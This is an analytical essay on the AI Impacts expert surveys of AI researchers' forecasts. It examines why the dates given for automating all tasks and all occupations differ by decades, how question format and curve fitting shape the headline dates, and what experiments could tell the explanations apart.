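# Whether Unstable Survey Answers Show That AI Researchers' Forecasts Rest on Weak Evidence

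## How the surveys turn individual answers into a headline date

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of surveys in which researchers who publish at leading AI venues estimate when machines will outperform people at various kinds of work, and how good or bad the consequences will be. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it with collaborators in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, the paper on the 2016 wave was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017, and policy analysts still cite the results when they need a single year to represent what AI researchers think.

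The 2023 survey produced two headline dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI). For every occupation (full automation of labor, or FAOL), the chance doesn't reach 50% until 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, even though an occupation seems to be little more than a collection of tasks and both dates came from the same pool of researchers in the same month. In the survey a year earlier, the dates were 2060 and 2164.

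Readers tend to pick one date and explain the other away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report for decision-makers, leads with 2047 and says the other date is later because full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the instruction for both questions was "Think feasibility, not adoption", and Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what explains the gap.

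A harsher reading is that answers which move by decades when "task" is swapped for "occupation" never reflected much of an opinion. Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, partly support this reading, since they count the sensitivity to wording as evidence against the forecasts' accuracy. Grace had already advised treating such guesses as only weak evidence when she was interviewed about the first wave in *Katja Grace on why expert opinion isn't a great guide* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018).

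The claim that the survey answers are a poor guide to the future is different from the claim that they have a weak *evidential basis*, and either could be true without the other. An evidential basis is the information and reasoning behind a judgement, as distinct from how confidently someone states it. A geologist with excellent data on a fault may still give different odds of an earthquake depending on how a journalist words the question, and someone with no evidence can repeat the same date for forty years. It is therefore an open question whether unstable answers show that AI researchers' opinions lack a stable grounding in evidence, and answering it requires some knowledge of how the surveys work.

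### Who answered

All four waves used nearly identical questions and drew respondents from the author lists of AI publication venues. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) says the 2016 and 2022 waves went to recent authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine learning conferences. The 2023 wave added ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

| Wave | Whom AI Impacts invited | Response rate | Respondents |
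|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Recent authors at NeurIPS and ICML | Somewhat higher than in 2023 | 352 |
| 2022 | A random half of 2021 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 17% | 738 |
| 2023 | 2022 authors at six venues | 15% | 2,778 |
| 2024 | 2023 authors at the same six venues | 10% | 1,580 |

The respondent counts come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The same page calls the 2024 wave the largest of its time, but its own figure for 2023 contradicts this. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a press account of the 2024 wave, reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses in December 2024, received 2,052 responses, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The team did not publish the results until September 2026, so the newest opinions in the series are almost two years old.

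The 2023 wave is the best documented. The team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. It described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views about AI risk would have less reason to self-select. It also ran a pilot with two random groups of about a thousand people each, offering $50 to the members of one group. That group responded at a substantially higher rate, and the team then extended the offer to everyone.

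Only 15% of the researchers contacted responded. Grace and colleagues used public information to compare samples of 369 responders and 589 non-responders. People working in industry were only 61% as common among responders as among non-responders, and highly cited authors (1,000 citations or more) answered at about 69% of the overall rate. Most of these traits had no significant association with the forecasts, but place of education did. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, and people in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, so full participation might have made the date slightly earlier. Who chose to respond matters for whether 2047 represents the views of the whole field, but much less for the gap between 2047 and 2116, since the same sort of people gave the answers behind both dates.

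The 2022 AI Impacts questionnaire asked for "current best guesses" and was estimated to take around 15 minutes. In 2023, only 7.6% of respondents said they had previously given a great deal of thought to when HLMI or something like it would arrive. Grace and colleagues reasonably cite this figure as reassurance that enthusiasts did not dominate the sample, but it also means that most of the dates are quick estimates from people who know the technology well and have not studied its timing.

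### From three answers to one year

Each respondent's forecast for HLMI consists of three years, each paired with a probability. Half the respondents get the *fixed-probabilities format*, in which they see 10%, 50% and 90% and, for each, state the number of years until HLMI is that likely to have arrived. The other half get the *fixed-years format*, in which they see future dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and state the probability that HLMI arrives by each.

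Suppose that an invented respondent, Ana, has the fixed-probabilities format. She answers 5 years for 10%, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. Those are three points on a curve that runs from zero today towards certainty in the far future, and the analysts need the rest of the curve. They fill it in with a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. Under it, the probability that the milestone has arrived within $t$ years is

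$$F(t)=\frac{1}{\Gamma(k)}\int_0^{t/\theta}x^{k-1}e^{-x}\,dx$$

where $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the total come to 1. Two numbers fix the curve. The shape $k$ governs how it bends (with a larger $k$, little happens at first and then the probability climbs), and the scale $\theta$ stretches or compresses the time axis. Fitting means choosing $k$ and $\theta$ so that the curve passes as near as possible to the respondent's three points. For Ana, $k=1.6$ and $\theta=15.6$ years do well: the curve stands at 9% after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 89% after 50. It misses slightly because two adjustable numbers cannot in general hit three points exactly.

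If Ana's beliefs really follow this curve, the question format should make no difference. If she were asked instead for the probabilities at 10, 20 and 50 years, she would say 23%, 50% and 89%, and the analysts would recover the same curve.

Another respondent, Ben, says 20 years for a 10% chance, 80 for 50% and 200 for 90%. Each of his dates is four times as far off as Ana's, so his curve has the same shape and a scale of 62.4 years. The analysts average the two curves' probabilities at each date to get the *aggregate forecast*.

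| Years from the survey | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 9% | 30% |
| 37 | 79% | 21% | 50% |
| 80 | 98% | 50% | 74% |
| 153 | almost 100% | 80% | 90% |

The average curve reaches 50% after about 37 years. This is the *median year*, so for a survey held in 2023 the headline date would be 2060. The same step with real data averages 1,714 curves for HLMI and 774 for FAOL.

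A date made this way is easy to misread. Ana puts the chance near four in five in 2060 and Ben puts it near one in five, so neither thinks the odds are even that year. The date also differs from the average of their own even-odds dates, which would be 50 years away. People often describe it as the median respondent's answer, but it isn't that either. The early end of the aggregate curve mostly reflects respondents with early forecasts, and the late end those with late forecasts, so a shift in one group can move the 10% date and leave the 90% date nearly unchanged.

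Some respondents write "never" or "infinity" instead of a number of years. In 2023 the analysts replaced these answers with 100,000,000 years. Someone who writes "never" three times therefore adds a flat line at zero to the average. If a tenth of the sample did this, the rest would have to average about 56% before the aggregate reached 50%.

The distant dates also depend more on the fitted curves than the near ones do. Respondents with the fixed-years format gave no answers for dates more than 50 years away, so a median 93 years away, as for FAOL, depends partly on how their curves continue past the last answer.

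### What counts as instability

People mean several things when they call these forecasts "unstable," and these kinds of instability do not all have the same implications for the evidence behind the forecasts.

Sometimes they mean that respondents disagree. Respondents do disagree widely, and Grace and colleagues point out that this limits how many of them can be close to the truth. But Ana and Ben could disagree with each other and still each give the same answers every year. Disagreement widens the aggregate curve even if no one changes their mind. Ana and Ben each put the 90% date ten times as far away as the 10% date, but in their average it is about nineteen times as far away. Disagreement may well be a sign that the evidence is thin, but that is a separate argument, which would apply equally if no one's answers ever changed.

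Instability in the stricter sense is a change in the answers when something else changes, either the wording or the date of the survey.

A *framing effect* is a difference in answers caused by how a question is asked, when each version asks about the same thing. If "all tasks" and "all occupations" describe the same event, the 69-year gap is a framing effect, and an enormous one. If respondents reasonably take them to be different events, some or all of the gap exists because they were answering different questions.

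*Volatility* is change in the aggregate forecast from one survey to the next, such as the fall in the HLMI date from 2060 to 2047. A sensible person's answer may need to change when there is news about AI, but not when only the wording of the question changes. There was plenty of news between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, including the launch of ChatGPT. Whether it justified a shift of thirteen years depends on how surprising it was.

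The evidence for the two also differs in strength, because of how the team assigns the questions. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that participants were randomly given either the HLMI question or the FAOL question. If respondents had chosen for themselves, researchers educated in Asia, who expect HLMI sooner, might have preferred one question, and the gap would then partly reflect who had answered it. Random assignment instead gives both groups roughly the same mix of optimists, sceptics, professors and engineers, and the larger the groups, the smaller the accidental differences. With 1,714 and 774 answers, and a gap of more than sixty years in each of the 2016, 2022 and 2023 waves, chance isn't a serious explanation, which leaves the difference between the questions.

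Respondents were randomly assigned to the FAOL or HLMI question, so the gap between their answers can be attributed to the question and everything that came with it. The FAOL group first estimated dates for four particular occupations, and only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Random assignment alone can't show how much each of these differences, or the wording of the question itself, contributed to the gap.

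Drop-outs could undo the benefit of the random draw if one version of a question drove away a particular kind of respondent. Few respondents dropped out in 2023, which leaves little room for this effect. Of those who answered anything, 95% reached the end, and according to AI Impacts, an average of 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it.

Changes in the forecasts between 2022 and 2023 may partly reflect changes in who answered, because respondents were not randomly assigned to a year. The two samples are mostly different people, recruited from different lists. The best available check is that the 58% of 2023 participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two conferences used to recruit the 2022 sample, held very similar opinions to the full 2023 group.

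A set of probabilities is *coherent* if it follows the rules of probability, for example that a part is never more likely than the whole. Some respondents' own answers are incoherent, which is an outright contradiction rather than a framing effect. Arrival within 10 years also counts as arrival within 20, so nobody can consistently give the shorter period the higher probability. Yet in 2023 the analysts discarded 555 answers from 206 participants whose probabilities fell as the years went on. These were a small share of the 17,793 answers checked, and some were surely due to misreading, but the published curves therefore come from data already cleared of the most obvious incoherence.

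The gap between tasks and occupations is harder to attribute to individual respondents. No respondent is on record as giving both dates, so none has contradicted himself. But an average of coherent sets of probabilities is itself coherent. So if doing all tasks entails doing all occupations, and the averages make the first far more likely than the second by 2047, then at least some of these researchers would have given incoherent answers if they had been asked both questions separately. The survey cannot identify them, or show what they would have said if they had seen the questions together and could have noticed the conflict and revised one of the dates.

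## Why tasks and occupations get dates decades apart

The HLMI and FAOL groups were alike, so the gap must come from what each group read. Grace and colleagues wrote the two definitions in the same pattern, and most of the clauses match.

| Part of the question | HLMI group | FAOL group |
|---|---|---|
| What machines must be able to do | "Every task" | Every occupation |
| Standard | Better and more cheaply than human workers | The same |
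| Human help | None ("unaided machines") | The same |
| State of the machines | They "can accomplish" the work | The same at first, but the closing sentence has "could be built" |
| Exemption | Aspects of the work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury | The same |
| Use in the economy | "Think feasibility, not adoption" | The same |
| Assumption about the world | Science continues "without major negative disruption" | None |
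| Run-up | No questions about occupations | Dates for four named occupations, then for a job the respondent expects to be among the last to go |

Nothing in the definitions makes FAOL the harder milestone, and two of the differences should make it come sooner. FAOL requires only that machines "could be built", so they need not exist yet. HLMI covers "every task", including things that nobody does for a living. The 39 individual tasks that the team also asked about include beating people at the game Angry Birds and outrunning them over five kilometres of city streets on two robotic legs.

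The last sentence of the FAOL definition describes machines that could "carry out the task better and more cheaply", where "the task" is an entire occupation, so it treats a job as one large task. Respondents may not have thought of jobs this way, and the two names may have widened the gap between their answers. "High-level machine intelligence" sounds like a property of software, while "full automation of labor" sounds like a change in the economy.

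### The gap in four waves

In every wave, the respondents who were asked about occupations gave much later dates.

| Wave | HLMI, median year | FAOL, median year | Gap | FAOL's distance as a multiple of HLMI's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

The 2024 figures come from Portfolio, which gives the HLMI date for 2022 as 2059 rather than 2060. Rounding is the most likely reason for the difference. Grace and colleagues put the 2022 forecast at 37 years. Adding 37 to 2022 gives 2059, but counting from the summer of 2022, when the survey took place, gives a date halfway between 2059 and 2060.

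The disagreement between the HLMI and FAOL dates has grown relative to how far away HLMI is expected to be. In 2016 the FAOL date was 2.7 times as far away as the HLMI date, and in 2024 it was 4.1 times as far. The gap in years has narrowed since 2022, from 104 to 56, but the HLMI date has also moved closer.

Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved forward by 13 years and the FAOL date by 48. This counts against one simple defence of the answers, which is that researchers expect jobs to take a fixed time longer than tasks, perhaps because robots need seventy more years to catch up with software. If that were so, news that brought the HLMI date forward would have brought the FAOL date forward by about the same amount. A defender would have to add that the same news also shortened the expected delay by 35 years.

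The FAOL median depends on extrapolated curves, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable, but its existence is not in doubt. In 2023 the aggregate forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, four years away, and a 10% chance of FAOL by 2037, fourteen years away. Both dates fall within the period that respondents' own answers covered.

### Why FAOL should not come later

If an occupation consists of tasks, then machines that can do every task can do every occupation. HLMI would then entail FAOL, and any future in which HLMI has arrived by some year $t$ would also be a future in which FAOL has arrived by $t$. The probabilities have to respect this:

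$$P(\text{FAOL by } t)\;\ge\;P(\text{HLMI by } t)\quad\text{for every year } t$$

The FAOL curve should therefore lie on or above the HLMI curve everywhere and reach 50% no later. If the chance of HLMI by 2047 is 50%, the chance of FAOL by then is at least 50%. FAOL could well come earlier, since machines might master every paid job and still be worse than people at some hobby. Grace and colleagues are a little more cautious, writing that reaching HLMI seems either to imply having already reached FAOL or to suggest being close to it.

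The respondents' answers imply the opposite. A smooth curve of the kind the analysts use, drawn through the published FAOL points (10% after 14 years, 50% after 93), gives about a 16% chance of FAOL by 2047. The HLMI curve gives 50%, so HLMI, supposedly the harder milestone, is about three times as likely as FAOL by that year.

Nobody answered both questions, but the group averages imply a minimum share of researchers who would have contradicted themselves if they had. Suppose every researcher had answered both questions separately and the averages had stayed the same. The average probability of HLMI by 2047 would then have been 34 points higher than that of FAOL. One person's answers can differ by at most 100 points, and only if that person calls HLMI certain and FAOL impossible. At least 34% of researchers would therefore have rated HLMI likelier than FAOL. Since hardly anyone holds views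 that extreme, the share would probably have been considerably larger, perhaps a majority.

All of this assumes that the entailment holds.

### Whether a job is more than its tasks

In one day, the caretaker of a village school might mend a tap, clear snow, let in the electrician and find a lost coat. Suppose each of his forty duties has its own machine, which does it better than he does and costs less than hiring a person for that duty alone. Forty specialised machines that stand idle most of the day could still cost the school more than one caretaker. Machines could therefore be better and cheaper at every task in a job without being the cheaper way to fill it.

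Even if machines could give injections, read charts and reassure patients better than any nurse, a hospital ward would still need a way to decide whom to see first when three alarms go off together. Much of being good at a job is noticing what needs doing, dropping one task for another, and knowing when the instructions no longer fit the situation.

The reply to both cases is that deciding whom to see first is also a task, and so is running the school's maintenance on a given budget. If "every task" includes these, the entailment holds. It fails only for someone who pictures a task as something narrow and well specified, with a clear start, a clear finish and a score. Machine learning researchers might easily picture tasks that way, because they regularly test systems on such tasks.

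The exemption in both questions covers judges and priests, who might otherwise be stronger counterexamples because people may want a human in those roles however well a machine performs. But the exemption may be easier to apply to tasks than to occupations. A respondent can strike "sit on a jury" off a list of tasks, but for an occupation he has to imagine the job without the part that requires a human and then judge what is left. Anyone who thought of a priest and forgot the exemption might have answered "never" to FAOL, and even a minority of such answers can push the average date back by decades.

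The respondents' answers could be consistent if they read "task" narrowly. But 2047 would then be their date for machines that beat people at each well-defined piece of work, and many of those machines could not do an ordinary job. People who cite 2047 as the date for human-level AI usually mean much more than that.

Combining the two groups' answers is sensible if HLMI and FAOL are the same event, because each group has then given an imperfect estimate of the same quantity. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pooled both groups and estimated a 20% chance that all tasks or occupations will be automatable by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, with the curve passing 50% in about 2073. If HLMI and FAOL are different events, 2073 is not a forecast for either one.

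### What might produce the gap

According to Portfolio, the team was still unsure of the cause of the gap after the 2024 wave but thought differences in the definitions and questions might contribute. Each possible explanation has implications, and other answers in the survey are evidence for or against some of them.

Researchers may think that whole jobs will stay hard to automate long after machines reach HLMI and can do every separate task. One set of questions comes close to testing this. The team asked respondents to suppose that HLMI had been achieved and to give the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 60%. Adding a delay of that length to the HLMI forecast gives even odds by roughly 2080, assuming the delay would be the same whenever HLMI arrived. That is more than thirty years before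 the FAOL date, even though being vastly better at every profession is a much higher bar than being somewhat better and cheaper. When a single question connected HLMI to professions, researchers' answers implied a much shorter delay than the seventy years between their HLMI and FAOL dates.

The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, raises a more direct objection to the delay. AI research is one of the tasks that HLMI covers, so if both dates are right, AI systems would do AI research better and more cheaply than people for about two generations while some occupations remained beyond them. He doubts that the world could stay so normal for so long. Many respondents seem to share at least part of the premise. Grace and colleagues asked about the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research and development could speed up technological progress more than tenfold in under five years, and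 the median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct. The objection is a good reason to think that the two dates do not belong to one considered picture of the future, though it can't establish which date is wrong.

Testing the questions led the survey team to suspect that some people think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". If so, the gap should mostly disappear when both questions cover only work done at a computer. This explanation is a little less likely because the 39 tasks include folding laundry, assembling Lego and wiring a house. But each respondent saw only four tasks, and some will have seen no physical ones.

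The team also suspected that some FAOL respondents were estimating when machines would actually replace workers, despite the instruction to think about feasibility. This is plausible for a careless minority. But it could explain the whole gap only if respondents made the strange forecast that employers would spend some seventy years paying people for work that machines could do better and for less.

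Earlier questions may have pushed FAOL dates later. Before dating FAOL, respondents dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named and dated a job likely to be among the last to be automated. A respondent who has just dated one job to 2090, for example, can hardly date all jobs to 2060. The HLMI group had no such exercise. If the earlier questions matter, FAOL dates should come earlier when FAOL is asked first, and HLMI dates should move later when people first have to name and date the hardest task they can think of.

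The exercise pointed FAOL respondents towards the right calculation, so calling this a bias in their answers would be misleading. All occupations are automatable only once the last one is. If ten jobs each have a 90% chance of being automatable by some year, and those chances are independent, the chance that all ten are automatable is only 35%. Real jobs are not independent, since one breakthrough could make many of them automatable, so the true figure would be higher, though still below 90%. Someone who answers for "every task" by imagining a typical task skips this step and gives a date that is too early. On this explanation, the HLMI date is the one that needs correcting, and it should be later.

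**Hard cases that come to mind unprompted.** The word "occupations" might have a similar effect without any run-up. A list of occupations quickly leads to surgeons, plumbers and prime ministers, while "tasks" may suggest items more like those elsewhere in the survey, and respondents expected most of those soon. In 2023 the aggregate forecast gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. (Psychologists have a theory of why spelling out the contents of a category changes its judged probability, and a later section takes it up.)

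The HLMI date suggests that respondents were not thinking of the hardest tasks. It is earlier than the date for one of the 39 tasks, solving a Millennium Prize problem (one of a set of famous open questions in mathematics). If that counts as a task for human workers, HLMI can't arrive until machines can do it. The conflict isn't clear-cut, because people have solved only one of the original seven problems and the rest may be beyond them, in which case machines could outdo human workers without solving any. Also, most of the people who gave a date for HLMI had not been asked about the prize problems.

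Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. Projecting that pace forward gave a median of 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This closeness isn't independent support for the earlier date, because 19 years is the figure for a typical area of AI, and HLMI requires even the slowest area to reach human level. We would expect the two figures to be close if researchers dated HLMI by thinking about typical tasks.

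**Disruption to science.** HLMI respondents were told to assume undisrupted science, but FAOL respondents were free to allow for wars, pandemics or a ban on research. This would lower their probabilities even if they regarded the two milestones as the same event. The chance by 2047 is 50% for the HLMI group and about 16% for the FAOL group. For disruption alone to explain that gap, researchers would have to believe that science has at most a 16/50 chance, or about one in three, of avoiding a major disruption over the 24 years to 2047.

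The timing fits even worse, because the risk of disruption builds up over time, so the two curves should start together and separate gradually. By 2027, only four years after the survey, the HLMI forecast is already 10%, while the smooth FAOL curve is at about 3%. By the same arithmetic, the chance of serious disruption within those four years would have to be about 70%. That part of the FAOL curve is an interpolation and could be off by a few points, but the gap still appears far too early. The missing assumption may explain some of the gap, but very little of it.

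The most likely causes seem to be that people picture a "task" narrowly and don't think of hard cases. The two may be linked, since people who imagine a task as something small and measurable will also tend to imagine one that is fairly easy to automate. The questions leading up to the FAOL question would then widen the gap by making the other group think of harder cases. This judgement rests on indirect evidence, and an experiment could overturn it.

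### How to separate the explanations

Some of this can be tested without a new survey, because AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers from 2023. Each person saw a random selection of the 39 tasks. If people who saw difficult tasks gave later dates for HLMI than people who saw easy ones, the examples affected what they took "every task" to mean. The comparison only works for people who saw the tasks before they gave a date for HLMI.

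Each FAOL respondent predicted when a job they expected to be among the last automated would go, and then when all jobs would. The second date can't sensibly be earlier than the first. If it is usually the same or slightly later, the respondents were reasoning from their hardest case. If it is often many decades later, something about the phrase "full automation of labor" is itself making the forecasts later.

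Measuring the contribution of each difference takes a new experiment, with three features that vary independently:

- The question is about every task or about every occupation.
- Respondents either go straight to it or first date several demanding cases, ending with the hardest they can think of. The cases are the same for everyone, except that one version has "performing surgery" and the other "surgeon".
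- The instruction to assume undisrupted science is either present or absent.

This makes eight groups. In 2023, 2,488 people answered one question or the other, enough for 311 in each group. Everyone should give a probability for the same year, such as 2050, so that the result doesn't depend on extending curves. Each feature's effect can then be measured by comparing two halves of the sample, with 1,244 people in each. Even if the answers were as spread out as probabilities can be, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, while the gap for 2047 was around 34 points.

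If disruption causes the gap, the gap should close whenever both groups get the same instruction about science. If the preceding questions cause it, the gap should close whenever both groups get the same ones. If the word "occupations" itself brings hard cases to mind, the gap should remain among people who go straight to the question and shrink among those who have just dated the hard cases, because both groups then have them in mind. If the gap stays the same size under all these conditions, that would suggest people understand the words differently. Telling half of each group that doing a whole job counts as a task would test the narrow reading of "task".

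At the end of the survey, every respondent should answer the question they were not originally asked, then see both answers side by side and have a chance to change either. Some would notice that they had rated the larger achievement as more likely, and would change a date. These respondents would not have had an opinion about how tasks and occupations differ until they saw the conflict, and it would be useful to know which date they changed. Others would keep both dates and explain what keeps a machine that can do every task from doing a surgeon's job, which would show that the gap is part of their forecast.

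## How the answer format and the curve fitting change the date

The answer format changes the date even when respondents are asked about the same milestone in the same words. Half are given probabilities and name years, and half are given years and state probabilities. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found even odds of HLMI after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities format and after 34 years in the fixed-years format. The fixed-years format also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022. A defender of the survey can say that the task and occupation groups gave different dates because they were asked about different things, but can't explain the format gap that way.

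The headline date of 2047 combines answers from both question formats. The fixed-probabilities answers alone would have given 2040, and the fixed-years answers alone 2057. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

### One event, two dates

The gap between the two answer formats is clearer evidence of a framing effect than the gap between tasks and occupations. The team assigned the formats at random, 875 people to one and 837 to the other, and both groups read the same definition of HLMI and the same instruction to assume undisrupted science. Both formats also elicit points on the same curve of probability over time. To be consistent, anyone who answers 20 years when asked for the date with a 50% chance must also answer 50% when asked about 20 years, whatever they think about jobs, robots or the economy.

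The difference is already there in the raw answers, which Adamczewski tabulates, so the fitted curves did not create it.

| Milestone | Median years named for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Median chance stated for 10 years, 20 years and the last date |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20, 50 | 10%, 30%, 50% (last date 40 years) |
| FAOL | 40, 70, 100 | 0%, 2%, 10% (last date 50 years) |

The answers that Ana, the invented respondent, gave earlier are the median fixed-probabilities answers for HLMI. Her curve gives a 23% chance of HLMI within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 82% within 40. Real respondents who were asked for the chances for the same periods typically said 10%, 30% and 50%.

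The answers about retail salespeople differ even more. When one group had to state the chance that machines could do the job by 2043, the median answer was 50%, and at least a quarter answered 30% or lower. When another group had to name the year for a 50% chance, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. If everyone had answered both questions and the distribution of answers to each had stayed the same, at least one in ten people would have contradicted themselves about this job, and probably many more.

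### Why the format might matter

One possible cause is anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have already seen. The fixed-years group sees a list of dates that ends 40 or 50 years away. Someone without a firm view may take the list as a hint about the sensible range and spread the probability across it, reaching a middling value only near the end. The fixed-probabilities group sees no dates and has to supply its own.

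If anchoring affects the answers, people should give a higher chance of HLMI within 20 years when 20 is the last date on the list than when it is the first. ESPAI has not tested this. An earlier survey mistakenly offered 40 years as the last date for HLMI and 50 for the other milestones, and Grace and colleagues kept the discrepancy so that the waves would stay comparable. The discrepancy can't be used to test for anchoring because the milestone changes along with the list.

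The different lists of years could, however, have widened the gap between HLMI and FAOL. If people gave the last date on a list the same probability whatever that date was, a list ending at 50 years would produce forecasts up to a quarter later than one ending at 40. But the average probability was 55% for HLMI within 40 years and 25% for FAOL within 50, so the longer list explains little of the gap. At 20 years, which is on both lists, the averages were 35% and 12%, so the gap is already large before any curve is fitted.

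The fixed-years group gave low answers for near dates as well as distant ones, including 10% for HLMI within ten years, compared with 23% on Ana's curve. This counts against another possible explanation, that people who state probabilities drift towards 50% because they are unsure. Such drift would make their answers too low for distant dates but too high for near ones.

The fixed-probabilities question may itself make dates earlier, because asking how many years it will take for the chance to reach 90% suggests that it will get there. Respondents who doubt this have to reject the question by writing "never", while the other format lets them enter a low probability. An experiment could test for this effect by offering "the chance will never get this high" as an ordinary answer.

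**Misread questions.** The answers that the analysts discarded for falling probabilities made up 3.1% of the total in 2023, compared with 1.8% in 2022. In 2023 they threw out another 117 answers, from 67 people, because the three probabilities added up to exactly 100% and the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere. (A second passage in the same appendix has different counts of people, so these numbers are approximate.)

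Answers that add up to 100% suggest that the respondent gave the chance of HLMI arriving in each period instead of the chance of it arriving by each date. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that HLMI arrives in the first ten years, a 30% chance that it arrives in the next ten, and a 50% chance that it arrives after that. If he enters 20, 30 and 50, the analysts will read 50% as the chance of arrival by the last date and record his even-odds date as 40 years away, when it should be 20. Because the numbers rise, the analysts will notice the mistake only if he also gives falling numbers somewhere else.

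This mistake makes fixed-years dates later, so it contributes to the format effect, but probably not much. If a tenth of the group made it without being detected, and each of them understated the chance within 20 years by 20 points, the group's average would fall by 2 points. The gap between the formats was more than 15 points, since the fixed-years average was 35% and the fixed-probabilities curve had passed 50% by then. Misreading is still worth separating from the other causes, because someone who misreads a question may know a great deal about AI.

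### A date from past progress

Grace and colleagues' 19-year projection from progress in researchers' own areas gives a date without asking anyone for a future year or the probability of a future event. If someone has worked in an area for $T$ years and it has covered a fraction $f$ of the distance to human level in that time, then at a constant pace

$$\text{years from starting work to human level}=\frac{T}{f}$$

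If someone has spent 5 years on speech recognition and thinks the field covered a quarter of the distance in that time, the whole distance would take 20 years at the same pace, leaving 15 to go.

| Route to a date, 2023 survey | Years away |
|---|---|
| HLMI, fixed-probabilities format | 17 |
| Projection from progress in the respondent's own area | 19 |
| HLMI, both formats combined | 24 |
| HLMI, fixed-years format | 34 |
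| FAOL, both formats combined | 93 |

The 19-year estimate is probably too long for a typical area. It assumes a constant pace, but 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and only 17% said the first half. The formula also counts from when the respondent started, and Grace and colleagues do not mention subtracting the years already worked. If they did not subtract them, the time remaining is shorter still, by 5 years for someone with the median time in an area.

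This method has the advantage of starting from something researchers have observed. But the fraction is a rough estimate, and the result depends heavily on it. If the speech researcher had said a fifth instead of a quarter, the time remaining would be 20 years, and if he had said a third, it would be 10.

It is also unclear how the areas add up to "every task". Some areas, such as reinforcement learning, are methods, and Grace and colleagues point out that a few very successful methods could automate everything while most others remained far from human level. But the slowest area may also delay HLMI. So although the projection falls close to the fixed-probabilities date, it doesn't show which format is right.

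### What the fitted curves add

Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 data to see how much the published dates depend on the analysts' choices. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced the results and open-source code for trying other choices.

Adamczewski objects to the gamma curve, which usually can't match all three of a respondent's answers, and to how the original analysts fitted it. They minimised the squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities. When the curve can't match all three answers, this method tends to match two and fit the third badly. One respondent put the chance of a milestone within 150 years at 90%, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%, which raises the odds several hundredfold. He judges that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor.

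He then tried a rule that penalises such errors more heavily, several other families of curves, and a flexible curve of his own that passes through all three answers. The aggregate forecast barely changed, and he writes that he does not fully understand why.

This may be partly because the analysts average probabilities rather than dates. For an FAOL respondent who gives the median fixed-years answers of 0%, 2% and 10%, three standard curves pass through the last two answers and stay below 1% at ten years.

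| Curve | Even odds of FAOL | Chance of FAOL within 93 years |
|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 142 years away | 28% |
| Gamma | About 160 years away | 26% |
| Log-normal | About 230 years away | 22% |

The choice of curve moves the date at which this person gives even odds by almost ninety years, but it changes their contribution to the average at 93 years by only about five percentage points.

### Beyond the last date on the list

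The published FAOL median is 43 years later than the last date that the fixed-years group saw, and the group's average probability for that date was only 25%. The fixed-probabilities group named its own years, with a median of 70 years for a 50% chance, so its answers do extend into the period after that date.

Different curves give similar aggregates, which is somewhat reassuring, but all of them eventually reach 100%. If someone thinks there is a 40% chance that some job will never be automatable, their curve would level off at 60%, and none of the fitted curves can do that. Comparing them therefore can't show how much this shared assumption affects the aggregates.

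At least 15% of the fixed-years group gave FAOL no chance of arriving within 50 years. Their three answers of zero are equally consistent with arrival in 200 years, in 2,000 years or never, so the later part of each fitted curve depends on the fitting procedure and not on the respondent's answers. This may be one reason the aggregate FAOL curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843. The median is also slightly uncertain, since Adamczewski's table gives 2110 for the original method, while the published date is 2116.

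Answers of "never" matter much less than the zeros. In 2022 Grace and colleagues replaced "never" with the longest time any other respondent had given, and in 2023 they replaced it with 100,000,000 years. They found that the choice of number had little effect on the results.

The mean answer for even odds of FAOL was 784,000 years, although the median was 70. In a group of about 390 people, each "never" adds roughly 260,000 years to the mean, so three such answers would account for it. By the same arithmetic, about two people wrote "never" for a 10% chance and four for a 90% chance. For even odds of HLMI, the mean was only 1,310 years, which is too low to include even one "never". People who thought of priests and juries and concluded that full automation would never happen therefore seem to have been too rare, at least in this format, to explain the late FAOL date.

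### Mean, median and the pooled date

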